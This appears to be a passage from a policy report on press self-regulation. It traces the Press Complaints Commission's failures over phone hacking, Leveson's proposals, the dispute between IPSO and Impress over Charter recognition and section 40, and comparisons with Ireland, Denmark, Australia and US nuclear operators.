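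The best evidence that the industry controlled the Press Complaints Commission comes from an attempt to reform it. Baroness Buscombe became chair in 2009 convinced that the Commission was independent, and said so in public. When she then planned a review of its governance, the industry told her that the review could not cover funding, independence or sanctions. The review produced 75 recommendations, none of which dealt with the main weaknesses. Buscombe contrasted the Commission with the Advertising Standards Authority, which is also funded by an industry levy but whose funders, she said, did not interfere.

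Lord Grade, an independent member of the Commission, defended its editors in his evidence. He said that they were often the first to condemn a breach, and that those with an interest in a case left the room. The Leveson Inquiry did not doubt his honesty but replied that the Commission followed its own precedents. Editors who judged a rival's case therefore helped set the rule for future cases, including any against their own paper, even if they left the room when those were heard.

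### A useful complaints service

People who complained to the Commission often praised it. Its staff were polite and hard-working, and they negotiated corrections and apologies that satisfied most complainants. The service was free, and complainants didn't need a lawyer. The staff could also act before publication. After three-year-old Madeleine McCann disappeared in Portugal in 2007, photographers pursued her family, and her father testified that the Commission quickly stopped them from taking pictures of her younger brother and sister. From 2003, a 24-hour helpline passed on people's requests that reporters leave them alone. The Commission's guidance on mental illness may have improved the language newspapers used, though the Leveson Inquiry could not be sure of the cause.

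When a newspaper settled a complaint through mediation, the Commission did not record a breach, so a publisher could offend repeatedly and keep a nearly clean record by settling late. In 2009 the Commission published 18 rulings against newspapers. According to an internal memorandum, just two publishers, the owner of the Express titles and the owner of The Sun and the News of the World, committed 142 breaches that year. The Commission did not publish this larger number, which dissatisfied readers and legislators both needed.

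Its strongest sanction was a critical ruling, which the paper had to print. Sir Christopher Meyer, chair from 2003 to 2009, argued that editors hated this more than a fine, and that fines would bring in lawyers and make a free, fast service slow and expensive. The Leveson Inquiry accepted that complaints should be free and fast but saw no reason why the same procedure had to deal with serious or repeated misconduct. It also found little sign that the rulings hurt. In 1995 Rupert Murdoch publicly rebuked Piers Morgan, then editor of the News of the World, after one of them, but Morgan recalled that he apologised in private for "all that press complaining thingamajig". (Murdoch did not remember using those words.)

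The Commission was more seriously limited in how it investigated. It could not demand documents or sworn evidence, so it relied mostly on exchanging letters with the paper's lawyers or managing editor. It could hold hearings but never did. It could also act without a complaint from the person affected, but it seldom did, partly because of an early embarrassment. In 1992 its first chairman protested at the treatment of the Princess of Wales, and it later emerged that she had tacitly agreed to the book behind the coverage. Tim Toulmin, a former director, said that the memory stayed with the Commission for years. The resulting caution shut out groups such as Travellers, who had no single named victim to put forward, and people who feared that a paper would retaliate.

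In 2003 Richard Thomas, the Information Commissioner, who enforced data-protection law, warned the Commission about illegal newsgathering. He had evidence that newspapers were buying private information from investigators who obtained it illegally, and he asked the Commission to condemn the practice. Meyer wanted the names of the journalists ("I wanted beef"), but Thomas would not supply them. After more than 16 months the Commission issued three pages of guidance that did not mention the prosecutions or the use of private investigators. Toulmin conceded that Thomas had probably approached the wrong body, but the Commission had presented itself to him as the regulator of the press.

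### The two phone-hacking inquiries

Early in 2007 the Commission opened an inquiry after Clive Goodman, who reported on the royal family for the News of the World, and Glenn Mulcaire, a private investigator paid by the paper, were convicted of intercepting voicemail messages. The Commission wrote to the editor, Colin Myler, who had arrived from New York weeks before. He replied that the hacking had involved one journalist. The Commission did not question Andy Coulson, the editor at the time of the hacking, saying he had resigned and was outside its authority. But in an earlier case it had questioned two Daily Mirror journalists after their dismissal, and its internal reviewer, Sir Brian Cubbon, had advised it to interview Coulson.

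The Commission asked mainly about future safeguards and did not ask how far the hacking had spread, although the judge who sentenced Goodman and Mulcaire had mentioned Mulcaire's dealings with others at the paper. In its May 2007 report, the Commission still said that no evidence had emerged of a conspiracy beyond the two men. It also argued against prison sentences for journalists who broke data-protection law. During drafting, Eve Salomon, an independent member, had warned against calling newspapers in general to account: "Fine if the industry wants it, but we don't want to alienate everybody!"

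That November, Meyer wrote to the chairman of PressBoF that the report had been well received, "effectively killing the case as an issue in Westminster and Whitehall". Because he was writing privately to the Commission's funders, the letter is better evidence of its aims than its public statements. An independent member's fear of alienating the industry is also significant, because the Commission answered doubts about its independence mainly by pointing to its majority of independent members.

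On 9 July 2009 The Guardian reported that the publisher of the News of the World had spent £1 million to settle hacking cases and keep them confidential. One victim was Gordon Taylor, head of the footballers' union. The Commission opened a second inquiry into whether the paper had misled it in 2007 and whether the hacking had continued.

This time the Commission had much more evidence. A reporter at the paper had emailed a transcript of Taylor's messages, marked for "Neville", which suggested that someone besides Goodman knew. The settlement with Taylor was very large. His lawyer, Mark Lewis, had spoken to a police officer about the case and put the number of victims at up to 6,000. The judge's remarks were still unexplained. But the paper issued denials, and senior police officers spoke publicly of only a handful of victims. The Commission again relied on letters to Myler, an executive at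 the company it suspected of misleading it. In November 2009 it announced that it had found nothing to suggest it had been misled. It also belittled The Guardian's reporting, saying it had fallen short of its "dramatic billing".

A lack of powers explains only part of this failure. The Commission could not compel the paper to hand over documents, but it could have asked for them and reported any refusal. It could also have said it did not know. Buscombe told the Leveson Inquiry she had felt trapped, because critics would have called the Commission useless if it had done nothing. In Núñez's models, a body that has discovered a fraud decides whether to disclose it. The Commission took a different risk by vouching for a member it had not properly examined, because anyone who later proved the hacking would also discredit the Commission.

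David Cameron, who became prime minister in 2010, testified that he had relied partly on the Commission's reports when he decided to employ Coulson. The Commission's reassurance also lost it some supporters in the industry. Alan Rusbridger, editor of The Guardian, resigned from the code committee in protest, and the editor of the Financial Times later said that the Commission had lost its credibility by criticising The Guardian.

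### A publisher leaves, then the politicians

Northern & Shell, publisher of the Express and Star papers, was the first large publisher to leave the system. It left in January 2011, before the worst revelations, by ceasing to pay PressBoF. The Commission could still say that it covered at least 90% of the press, but it had lost one of the publishers that most needed watching. Readers had made 719 complaints about the Express titles in 2009, nearly as many as the 790 about all the papers of Murdoch's British company.

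Northern & Shell said that the Commission was a club for other publishers, but the company had other motives too. Meyer had attacked Peter Hill, the editor of the Daily Express, on the radio over false stories about Madeleine McCann's parents, for which the paper had to pay substantial damages. Richard Desmond, the company's owner, telephoned Hill that night to console him. Hill also complained that the Commission no longer kept complainants out of court.

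That complaint was reasonable, because part of what the Commission offered its members was protection from the courts. In 2009, when Northern & Shell was wavering over its membership, Meyer urged Desmond to stay, arguing that a subscription of about £167,000 a year cost less than legal fees and kept the government from legislating. Members who had paid for protection were hard to discipline. According to Buscombe, three editors threatened to leave after rulings against them, though the editors disputed her account. The Leveson Inquiry thought the problem existed whether or not she was right, since everyone at the Commission knew that a big paper could leave.

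On 5 July 2011 The Guardian reported that the News of the World had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a schoolgirl who went missing in 2002. The public reacted far more strongly than it had to earlier cases, in which the victims were mostly famous. The next day the Commission withdrew its 2009 report and announced a review of its funding, sanctions and independence, which had been off limits two years before. On 8 July Cameron said the Commission had failed and announced the inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson. In March 2012 the Commission agreed to hand over its staff and assets to a successor.

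### Leveson's findings and design

The Leveson Inquiry found in November 2012 that the Commission "was not a regulator", because it lacked the independence, powers, sanctions and money to be one. It was a complaints and mediation service. Two men who had run it largely agreed. Lord Black, a former director who by then chaired PressBoF, said he had never believed it to be a regulator, and Wakeham said regulating the press had never been his task. Yet the Commission called itself a self-regulator for the press on its website, and it rebuked an academic who wrote in 2011 that it was only a mediator. This confusion was itself harmful, because politicians who believed a regulator already existed had less reason to create one.

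Of Leveson's 92 recommendations, 47 concerned the regulation of news publishers, by the count of Discover Leveson, a guide to the inquiry. The Leveson Inquiry's *Summary of Recommendations* proposes a new self-regulatory body that the industry would still organise and pay for, but under conditions aimed at each of the faults above:

- An appointment panel with a substantial majority of people independent of the press would choose the board, and no serving editor could sit on it.
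- The board and the industry would agree on funding four or five years ahead, so that publishers could not cut it after an unwelcome ruling.
- The board would adopt the code. Serving editors could advise on it but no longer control it.
- The board could open investigations itself, and members would have to cooperate. For serious or systemic breaches it could fine a publisher up to 1% of turnover, to a maximum of £1 million.
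- The board would have to record every breach that it considered and publish each paper's record.

The cap on fines looks low for the case that prompted the inquiry. The Guardian reported that the publisher of the News of the World had already spent about £1 million to keep hacking claims quiet. The investigations and the published record would probably matter more than a fine to a company of that size.

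Leveson did not want to force anyone to join, but he said the system would not be effective unless it covered every significant news publisher. He therefore looked for incentives. The body would offer cheap arbitration of legal claims, and a court could make a publisher that had not joined pay its own legal costs even if it won.

Leveson's main new proposal was recognition, in which an outside authority, preferably Ofcom, would certify that the self-regulator met criteria set in law, then check again after two years and every three years after that. Earlier inquiries had asked the press to improve its bodies and then dispersed, leaving nobody to check. The recognition authority would be permanent and would examine the self-regulator, but would have no role in judging newspapers.

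### Did the owners' control cause the failures?

O'Malley gives the standard explanation, that the bodies failed because press owners funded and controlled them and did not want strict standards to limit their commercial freedom. He regards this as capture. The outline of the three bodies' history supports much of this explanation.

| Body | Independent members | Who paid | Strongest sanction | What ended it |
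|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Council of the Press, 1953 | None | Owners | Criticism | A Royal Commission's call for a deadline and a law, 1962 |
| Press Council, 1963 | A fifth at first | Publishers | Criticism | Calcutt's first report, 1990 |
| Press Complaints Commission, 1991 | A majority | Publishers, through PressBoF | Criticism that the paper had to print | Phone hacking, 2011 |

Independent members went from having no seats to holding a majority, yet the last body failed more spectacularly than the others. This suggests that independent members make little difference while the industry controls the funding and the code and is free to leave. The history cannot show which of these three mattered most, because all of them were present throughout. Funding alone probably does not explain the failures, given Buscombe's account of the advertising body.

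The Leveson Inquiry described a cycle in which a crisis leads to public pressure, limited reform, a brief improvement and then decline until the next crisis. Harker and colleagues find this too neat. The three Royal Commissions were mainly about ownership and closures, and the one in 1962 wanted the council to do more research. Governments often used inquiries to calm their own MPs or to avoid passing a law. Harker and colleagues instead see a trend. As papers lost readers and advertising to television, they had more reason to print sensational stories, and their relations with politicians became more hostile.

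If that is right, the 1953 council is weak evidence about whether self-regulation can control misconduct, because this was only one of several things people wanted from it. The stronger evidence comes from 1990 and 2011. But the correction does not vindicate the industry. O'Malley's explanation of why the bodies were weak and Harker and colleagues' explanation of why ministers left them weak can both be true.

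Harker and colleagues disagree with the historian Adrian Bingham about what a government should do. Writing in 2016, Harker and colleagues thought the best tactic for winning further concessions was probably to do nothing and keep the threat of a law in the background. Bingham is less hopeful, and thinks last chances do not work on an industry as resourceful and well connected as national newspapers. The phone-hacking case supports Bingham's view. The News of the World hacked Milly Dowler's phone seven years after the government had dropped its threat, and none of the concessions the government had won with that threat gave the Press Complaints Commission the means to find out.

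### The argument from press freedom

The industry argues that any law on press standards, however mild, would give politicians a way to control the papers that investigate them. Meyer said that "liberty and self regulation are inextricably linked". The owners had an obvious interest in this argument, and their papers gave it far more space than they gave the replies. That does not make the argument wrong, and some of the fiercest critics of the press opposed Calcutt's tribunal because it could have stopped stories before publication.

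O'Malley replies that the state already restricts newspapers through laws on official secrets and contempt of court without destroying their freedom. Broadcasters work under a statutory regulator and, in his view, keep higher standards than the press. But one of his own examples supports his opponents' case. Police investigated Amelia Hill, one of the two Guardian reporters who broke the Dowler story, under the Official Secrets Act because she refused to reveal her sources. They dropped the case.

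The Commission failed over phone hacking, but a statutory regulator might have failed too. The Commission's reassurances were worthless, and senior police officers, who had all the legal powers it lacked, had also said in public that there were few victims. Reporters, lawyers and a handful of politicians kept the case alive. A statutory regulator that accepted the word of the police might have made the same mistake, and one that answered to ministers might have been slow to embarrass a prime minister who had employed Coulson. That risk is a good reason to keep ministers away from individual cases, but a much weaker reason to let editors write the code and owners set their regulator's budget.

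Under Leveson's plan, the law would set the criteria for recognition and require the government to protect press freedom, while the board would have no power to prevent publication. Most publishers opposed even this limited use of statute, and in March 2013 the main parties agreed to create the recognition body by Royal Charter instead of an Act of Parliament.

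## Press regulators with and without legal recognition

The Queen granted the Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press on 30 October 2013. It set up the Press Recognition Panel, which decides whether a self-regulatory body meets 29 criteria based on Leveson's recommendations but does not judge newspapers itself. A body that passes becomes an "approved regulator". Applying is voluntary, and only Impress, whose members are mostly small publishers, has passed. Most large newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which publishers created in 2014 to replace the Press Complaints Commission and which has never sought recognition.

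The two bodies work under the same libel law and answer to the same public, so comparing them avoids some of the differences that distort comparisons between industries. But the largest difference remains because publishers chose which body to join, and those with the most to fear from a strict regulator had the most reason to avoid it.

### The Panel and its criteria

Parliament protected the Panel from politicians. Any change to the Charter needs a two-thirds majority of those voting in the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish Parliament, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Annual report on the recognition system* (2025), and neither ministers nor publishers choose the Panel's board. The Panel reviews an approved regulator on the timetable Leveson proposed and can withdraw recognition at three months' notice.

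The Press Recognition Panel's *Cyclical review of the recognition of IMPRESS under the Royal Charter* (2025) sets out the criteria in full. They keep the main parts of Leveson's design, but some lesser-known ones matter just as much in practice. An approved regulator must be able to order an apology as well as a correction, even when a story has wronged a group and no single victim can be named. It must run a hotline for journalists who are told to break the code. It must also offer arbitration of legal claims that costs the claimant little or nothing, and admit any publisher on fair terms.

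### The costs rule

Parliament put the incentives to join an approved regulator in an ordinary statute, the Crime and Courts Act 2013. Section 34, in force since November 2015, exposes publishers that haven't joined one to exemplary damages, extra damages meant to punish outrageous conduct. Publishers have largely escaped that risk by settling claims before trial, as the Press Recognition Panel concedes. The stronger incentive was section 40, which changed who paid legal costs.

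In an English court, the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. Under section 40, a court would not usually have made a member of an approved regulator pay the claimant's costs, even if the member lost. A publisher that could have joined such a regulator but had not would usually have had to pay the claimant's costs, even if it won. Judges could have made exceptions to either rule if arbitration could not have settled the dispute, or if the result would have been unjust.

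To see how much this was worth, suppose a trial costs each side £100,000, the loser normally pays both sides' costs, and the newspaper has an 80% chance of winning.

| The newspaper's position | Pays if it wins | Pays if it loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | Nothing | £200,000 | £40,000 |
| Section 40, member | Nothing | £100,000 | £20,000 |
| Section 40, non-member | £200,000 | £200,000 | £200,000 |

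Joining would save this newspaper £180,000 on average, but only £20,000 of that is a reward for members. The other £160,000 is a penalty for staying out. The penalty is largest for a newspaper that is in the right. With an even chance of winning, the paper would pay £100,000 on average under the usual rule, and staying out would add another £100,000. With an 80% chance, staying out would add £160,000.

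The publishers' best argument against section 40 was that a paper that had printed the truth could win in court and still have to pay both sides' legal costs, and that a claimant with a weak case could use that threat to force a settlement. Supporters answered that any paper could avoid the penalty by joining an approved regulator, and that the rule also protected members from rich people who threaten ruinous lawsuits. The Liberal Democrats told the Panel that opponents had presented only the half of the rule that hurt publishers. Both sides' arguments are fair, but the supporters' answer does not help a newspaper that objects on principle to joining any body approved under a state charter.

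Section 40 never took effect because no minister issued the order it required. In November 2016, a week after Impress won recognition, the government consulted the public on whether to bring it into force or repeal it. National newspapers printed coupons that readers could cut out and send in to support repeal. The government announced in March 2018 that it would repeal the section, but did not introduce a bill until November 2023. It defeated a compromise amendment that would have kept the protection for members and dropped the penalty, even though this would have preserved only a ninth of the incentive in the invented case.

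Ministers argued during these debates that IPSO's existence had removed the need for section 40, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *A Review of IPSO’s Complaints Process and Related Issues* (2024). Yet IPSO had not sought the recognition that section 40 was meant to encourage. The prime minister called an election on 22 May 2024. Labour, then in opposition, had once supported the Leveson system but let the Media Act through in the last days of the parliament, and section 40 was repealed by 24 May.

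The politicians had therefore protected only one half of the scheme, and perhaps the wrong half. Changing the Charter takes a two-thirds majority, but an ordinary majority could remove publishers' reason to care about it. The Panel had complained about this for years. Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive* reports that the Panel's then chair, David Wolfe, was still asking for section 40 a decade after victims had testified to the Leveson Inquiry. A threat that ministers can avoid carrying out by doing nothing is not much stronger than the "last chances" of earlier decades.

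### Who runs them and who pays

On paper, IPSO is stronger than the Press Complaints Commission. Its members sign contracts that let it investigate them and fine them up to £1 million. Most of its board members are independent, and an appointment panel selects them. According to IPSO's *News & analysis*, Dame Julia Unwin, a former charity chief executive, became the panel's chair.

The old problems with funding and rules remain. Publishers pay IPSO through the Regulatory Funding Company, which they control, much as they paid the old Commission through PressBoF. In 2024 they agreed what IPSO describes as a five-year funding deal. That is long enough to meet the Charter's criterion on the length of funding, and it makes it harder for publishers to cut the budget after an unwelcome ruling. But the Panel points out that IPSO could make the reforms needed to meet the other criteria only with the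 funding company's support. The publishers also kept their old code of practice, as The Transparency Project notes, and editors still write it.

Most of Impress's money, by contrast, has come through a second charity from a trust set up by the family of Max Mosley, the former head of motor racing's governing body. In 2008 Mosley won a privacy case against the News of the World over a story about his sex life. Publishers argued that someone with this grievance should not finance a press regulator, and their trade body, the News Media Association, went to court to challenge the Press Recognition Panel's decision to recognise Impress. In October 2017 two judges held that each of the association's six main arguments lacked any foundation. The association began an appeal, then withdrew it and paid the Panel's costs.

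The court ruled on whether the Charter allows the arrangement, not on whether it is a good one. Because a donor's grant funds Impress, it loses little income if a member leaves over a ruling. The Press Complaints Commission never had that protection. But Impress depends on continued donations, which its small members could hardly replace. Critics of the press have also never had to explain why they would accept a regulator financed by, for example, a newspaper owner's family trust. Mosley died in 2021, and the Panel found in 2025 that Impress had a budget to March 2029 and enough money to do its work.

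| | IPSO | Impress |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Most large newspaper and magazine publishers | Mostly small, local and online publishers |
| Recognition | Never sought | Since October 2016 |
| Main source of money | Publishers, through a company they control | Charitable grant |
| Who decides the code | Mainly editors | Its board, with advice from a committee |
| Standard for a major investigation | Breaches "serious and systemic" | Breaches "serious or systemic" |
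| Largest fine | £1 million | 1% of a title's turnover, up to £1 million |
| Fines imposed | None by May 2026 | None by April 2025 |

The table leaves out publishers that joined neither regulator, such as the Guardian and the Financial Times, which handle complaints themselves. The editors of both had turned against the old Commission over phone hacking, yet neither newspaper concluded that an approved regulator was the answer.

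### How IPSO has used its powers

The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) reports that IPSO has never fined a publisher or opened a standards investigation, its procedure for examining a publisher's conduct beyond a single complaint. It also reports that IPSO cannot require a publisher to apologise, and it compares three years of complaints.

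| Year | Complaints rejected or assessed | Investigated | Upheld at a hearing | Upheld, as a share of those investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,876 | 364 | 52 | 14% |
| 2024 | 6,524 | 307 | 43 | 14% |
| 2025 | 6,284 | 364 | 53 | 15% |

The Panel emphasises that IPSO upheld fewer than 1% of complaints in each year. This criticism is weaker than it looks, because people complain about things the code does not cover, and one unpopular article can attract hundreds of complaints. *IPSO Annual Report*, a summary on the trade site Journalism.co.uk, records 463 complaints about The Spectator, a weekly magazine, all of which IPSO rejected. Without reading the complaints, nobody can tell whether IPSO was lax or sensible to reject them. A regulator could also raise the percentage it upholds by discouraging weak complaints, without making newspapers any better.

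IPSO's preferred figure, that 68% of its investigations in 2025 ended in a "favourable outcome for complainants", is no more informative. If the figure refers to the 364 cases in the table, about 248 complainants had such an outcome, of whom 53 won a ruling and the rest settled. IPSO also reported that investigations rose to 555, but that total includes 191 duplicate or secondary complaints of a type that earlier figures left out. Without them, the number was back at its 2023 level.

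The settlements matter more than either percentage because a publisher that settles avoids a finding that it broke the code, as in the old Commission's mediated cases. Many complainants may be happy with a settlement, but other readers learn less about the paper's record, and IPSO has fewer recorded breaches to establish a pattern. The campaign group Hacked Off also says that almost a thousand complainants gave up in 2025. Sparkes and Chivers (2026), in *Untrusted and unaccountable*, blame a process that takes five or six months to reach a ruling and sets unpaid members of the public against publishers' professional staff. They work for a group that wants IPSO replaced. Some of those complainants may have dropped out because they had a poor case, but a regulator looking for misconduct would want to know which ones.

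The most serious criticism of IPSO is its lack of standards investigations, which the wording of its rules may help to explain. Under the Charter, a regulator must be able to investigate breaches that are serious or systemic, but Sparkes and Chivers point out that IPSO's threshold requires both. A regulator that needs signs of a pattern before it can investigate may never discover the pattern. The phone hacking known about in 2007, for example, was plainly serious, but the evidence that it was systemic emerged only later.

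IPSO's power to fine may keep editors careful even if it is never used. In the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, an overseer can keep a self-regulatory body strict without ever intervening, but only because everyone believes the overseer would act. IPSO has gone more than eleven years without fining anyone, so its members may doubt that it would. The number of upheld complaints has stayed steady, which gives no sign that conduct is improving, though three years of complaints are far too few to measure this.

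IPSO rejects this criticism, saying in *10 years of regulated journalism* that it is driving up standards and showing the public the value of regulated news over unregulated content. It also provides help that complaint figures do not include. In 2025 it trained more than 800 journalists and students and issued 45 privacy notices, which warn newspapers that somebody does not want to speak to reporters. These notices continue the old Commission's most useful service and may prevent more distress than a fine would.

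External reviewers have judged IPSO more favourably than the Press Recognition Panel has. Sir Bill Jeffrey, a former senior civil servant, examined its governance and operations in 2023. According to IPSO, he reaffirmed the benefits of its independence and the strength of its processes, and raised possible new sanctions for its board to discuss. But IPSO commissioned the review, so it carries less weight than a finding by an authority that could withdraw something IPSO needed. The Panel's judgements are also biased, because the Panel exists to promote the system that IPSO refuses to join. Its chair, Kathryn Cearns, spoke of IPSO's "regulatory capture by its publishers" in the Panel's *IPSO fails to protect children, victims of crime, and the public* (2024).

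IPSO could settle much of the argument about its independence by applying for recognition. It told the Panel that it "does not intend to seek recognition under the Royal Charter", according to IPSO's *News & analysis*. Some publishers object to the Charter on principle, but the refusal also means that outsiders must judge IPSO's independence mainly from what IPSO and the people who want to replace it say.

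### A recognised regulator with little to regulate

The Panel's third review of Impress shows what recognition involves. Its staff collected evidence from Impress, invited comments from the public and member publishers, and visited twice to inspect case files. On 22 April 2025, the board assessed Impress against each criterion and found that it met them all. The next review will begin in November 2028, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025).

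The Panel focuses more on whether Impress has the right powers and procedures than on whether they have changed anyone's behaviour. Impress told the board that it had never issued a fine but would in an appropriate case, and the board accepted this. Impress also said that it was actively monitoring certain publishers and that an investigation could follow. It rarely received requests for warnings against press intrusion, the service for which IPSO issued 45 notices. The Panel had also just received an email alleging that Impress had broken the criteria in handling a complaint. It decided to go ahead because it could open a separate review if the allegation proved true.

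Neither IPSO nor Impress has fined anyone, so IPSO's lack of fines does not by itself prove that it is weak. The two cases differ because the regulators have different kinds of members. Totnes Pulse, which published *Inaccurate, misleading and intrusive press reporting is causing serious harm*, is a typical Impress member, a local news site in Devon. A publisher like that has little reason to hire private investigators on the scale that the News of the World did, and lacks the money to do so. Impress might be excellent at disciplining a national tabloid, but no national tabloid has ever been a member.

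Having only one recognised regulator also gives the Press Recognition Panel some reason to be lenient, because if it withdrew recognition from Impress, it would have no approved regulator left to oversee. Nothing in the 2025 review suggests that it was lenient. But when the Panel consulted later that year on how the criteria apply to online and AI-generated material, the only response came from Impress, according to the Panel's *Decision on guidance on the Royal Charter*. The Panel therefore had no outside views on the matter except those of the body it oversees, which is awkward even if both are honest.

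### A possible new incentive

In June 2026 the government published a Green Paper, or consultation document, that may provide a substitute for section 40. In it, the government considered a law requiring social media platforms to make trustworthy news easy to find. This prominence could be valuable to publishers, who depend on platforms to reach many of their readers. The government could attach conditions to it without making publishers pay the costs of court cases they win.

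Whether this would help recognition depends on the definition of "trustworthy". The consultation starts from a definition in the Online Safety Act 2023, which law firm Pinsent Masons summarises as covering publishers with editorial control, a standards code and a way to resolve complaints. IPSO's members could meet that test, and so could a paper that handles its own complaints, so both would get the benefit without an independent check. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes response to the Government’s media Green Paper consultation* (2026) calls the definition too broad, and the Panel wants only publishers in the recognised system to get the benefit.

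The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP statement on the Government's Media Green Paper* (2026) notes that the Culture Secretary publicly questioned how few complaints IPSO upheld and why it had never fined anyone. The Panel also objects that IPSO's code does not protect groups against discrimination, so following it would be a poor sign of trustworthiness when the government is worried about social tensions.

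Publishers are resisting a stricter test, as they resisted section 40. The News Media Association (2026) says new criteria would create "winners" and "losers" and damage public trust. By late November, its chief executive, Theo Bamber, was making the case in a letter in local newspapers, which asked readers whether they would rather choose their news or let the government decide for them. *Questions of Trust*, Petley's scathing piece on Hacked Off's website, calls this a rhetorical trick. The question is loaded, but the worry behind it is reasonable, because a minister who helps decide which news is trustworthy would be tempted to misuse that power. The Panel answers that recognition exists to keep that decision away from ministers. This would persuade more people if most of the press had not spent a decade treating recognition itself as state control.

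### Ireland: a small advantage in court

Ireland is a useful comparison because several British publishers sell Irish editions. The owners of The Sun and the Daily Mirror have stayed out of the recognised system in Britain, but their Irish titles belong to the Press Council of Ireland, which has legal recognition.

Irish newspapers and journalists set up the Press Council of Ireland in 2007. At the time, the government was preparing to reform defamation law and had published a privacy bill that the industry disliked. The Defamation Act 2009 allowed the justice minister to recognise a press council that met certain conditions, including a majority of independent directors. The Act also gave publishers a defence for fair and reasonable reporting on matters of public interest. When judging whether a member's reporting was fair, courts had to consider how far the paper had followed the council's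 code and the decisions of its Press Ombudsman, who handles complaints first.

Publishers had only a mild incentive to join the Irish press council. A member could still lose in court, and a paper outside the council could ask for similar credit if it followed equivalent standards. Yet the national newspapers joined, including some owned by companies that rejected the British system, so British publishers probably do not object to legal recognition itself. They may object to the penalty in section 40 or to the powers that came with recognition. The Irish council cannot fine its members, and its main sanction is to have them publish rulings against them.

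The comparison cannot separate those two explanations. Irish publishers had other reasons to cooperate. Defamation cases in Ireland were notoriously expensive, so even slight help in court was worth having, and publishers also faced the threat of the privacy bill. The council predated the Act, so publishers may have joined because they expected a reward, not because they had already received one. It also was not created in response to a scandal its founders had caused.

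As for independence, the council reviews its own ombudsman's decisions and sometimes sides with newspapers. In the Press Council of Ireland's *Appeal No. 2474/2026* (2026), it found that the ombudsman had based a decision against the Irish Independent partly on points the complainant had not raised, and agreed that she had misapplied a principle of the code. The appeal shows that publishers still have a real chance to contest rulings under a recognised regulator, which British opponents of the Charter rarely mention. One successful appeal is not evidence of bias, and a body that enforces its procedures against its own officials may be fairer to everyone.

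### Denmark: membership by law

Denmark's press council doesn't have to recruit newspapers and broadcasters, because the Media Liability Act of 1991, on which it is based, covers them automatically. Online publications can choose to register, which gives them legal privileges as well as duties. A judge leads the council, and its members include journalists, editors and members of the public. It is therefore not really a self-regulatory body as this report uses the term, although the industry takes part in its decisions.

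Denmark's statutory press council can order an outlet to publish its criticism, and an editor who refuses can be prosecuted. The council cannot itself fine an outlet for bad journalism. Coverage is about as complete as it can be, because a publisher cannot leave the system by ceasing to pay, as Richard Desmond did in Britain. The council has not turned the Danish press into a tool of the government, which counts against the strongest claims British publishers make about any law on press standards.

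But full coverage did not prevent a scandal similar to phone hacking. In 2014 it emerged that the gossip magazine Se og Hør had paid a man with access to payment-card records to tell it where celebrities and members of the royal family were spending money. Courts later convicted several people, including former editors. Although the law could keep publishers under the council's oversight, the council judged published stories and outlets' ethics, and had no practical means of discovering a secret source inside a payments company. Police and a former employee's revelations mattered more than the council, as reporters and lawyers had in Britain.

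Denmark's circumstances also complicate the comparison. It has a small press, a tradition of cooperation between industries and the state, and public subsidies for news, so its publishers may accept legal duties that British owners would fight. A British government that copied the statute would not gain the trust that makes it work in Denmark, and it would face national newspapers with far more experience of defeating governments.

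### Australia: a threat and a departure

The Australian Press Council, founded in 1976, had no compulsory membership or legal recognition and relied on publishers' money and goodwill. After the News of the World scandal, the Australian government appointed a former judge, Ray Finkelstein, to examine media regulation. His March 2012 report proposed a government-funded statutory council.

Faced with the threat of a law, most publishers promised the existing council more money and agreed to give four years' notice before leaving. Seven West Media, which owned Perth's daily newspaper, The West Australian, instead left within weeks and set up its own complaints body. The pre-emption model treats an industry as a single actor, but this large firm evidently thought it could keep a law away alone and give up less freedom. Such a threat can therefore strengthen a shared body's finances while reducing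 how much of the industry it covers.

The Australian government then proposed a system similar to Britain's. In March 2013, the same month that British parties agreed on a Royal Charter, it introduced a bill under which an official would approve self-regulatory bodies. Publishers outside an approved body would lose their exemption from privacy law. Newspapers attacked the plan fiercely, and the government withdrew it within days because it did not have the votes. Like section 40 in Britain, the bill would have penalised publishers that stayed out, but neither penalty ever took effect.

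Penalties might still work on newspapers under different conditions. In this case, a few companies owned most of Australia's newspapers, the government was weak and close to an election, and Seven West may have disliked the council for reasons unrelated to the inquiry. The episode is better evidence of how a body can make leaving harder. The notice period required only a contract, not a statute, and it stayed in force after the threat that had produced it passed. When the Australian journalists' union decided in 2021 to quit the council, it had to give four years' notice.

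## Nuclear operators, stockbrokers and auditors after their scandals

American nuclear operators, stockbrokers and auditors have all had self-regulatory bodies that, unlike the British press bodies, worked alongside a government regulator. The nuclear operators' body still inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the country. The stockbrokers' body ignored evidence for years that its most powerful members were overcharging investors, but survived after the government made it reorganise. The auditors' body closed in 2002, while one of the largest accounting firms, which had just passed its review, was collapsing. Congress replaced the auditors' body with a statutory board.

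### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "independent barony", according to Joseph Rees's 1994 study, "Hostages of Each Other". Afterwards, the utilities knew that one careless company could turn the public against every reactor in the country. This is an extreme case of the reputation commons that Barnett and King describe.

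The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies, and its report describes how INPO inspected plants. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched people work and tested control-room crews in a simulator. Writing and reviewing the report took another week or two. INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and the plant had to set out how it would fix each problem.

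Once a year, INPO's president gathered the heads of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. Chief executives would care most about the opinion of these peers, and any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to them on the spot. A bad grade stood out because about 40% of plants received a 1, the best grade, and only 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1, which one former nuclear executive compared to receiving an Academy Award.

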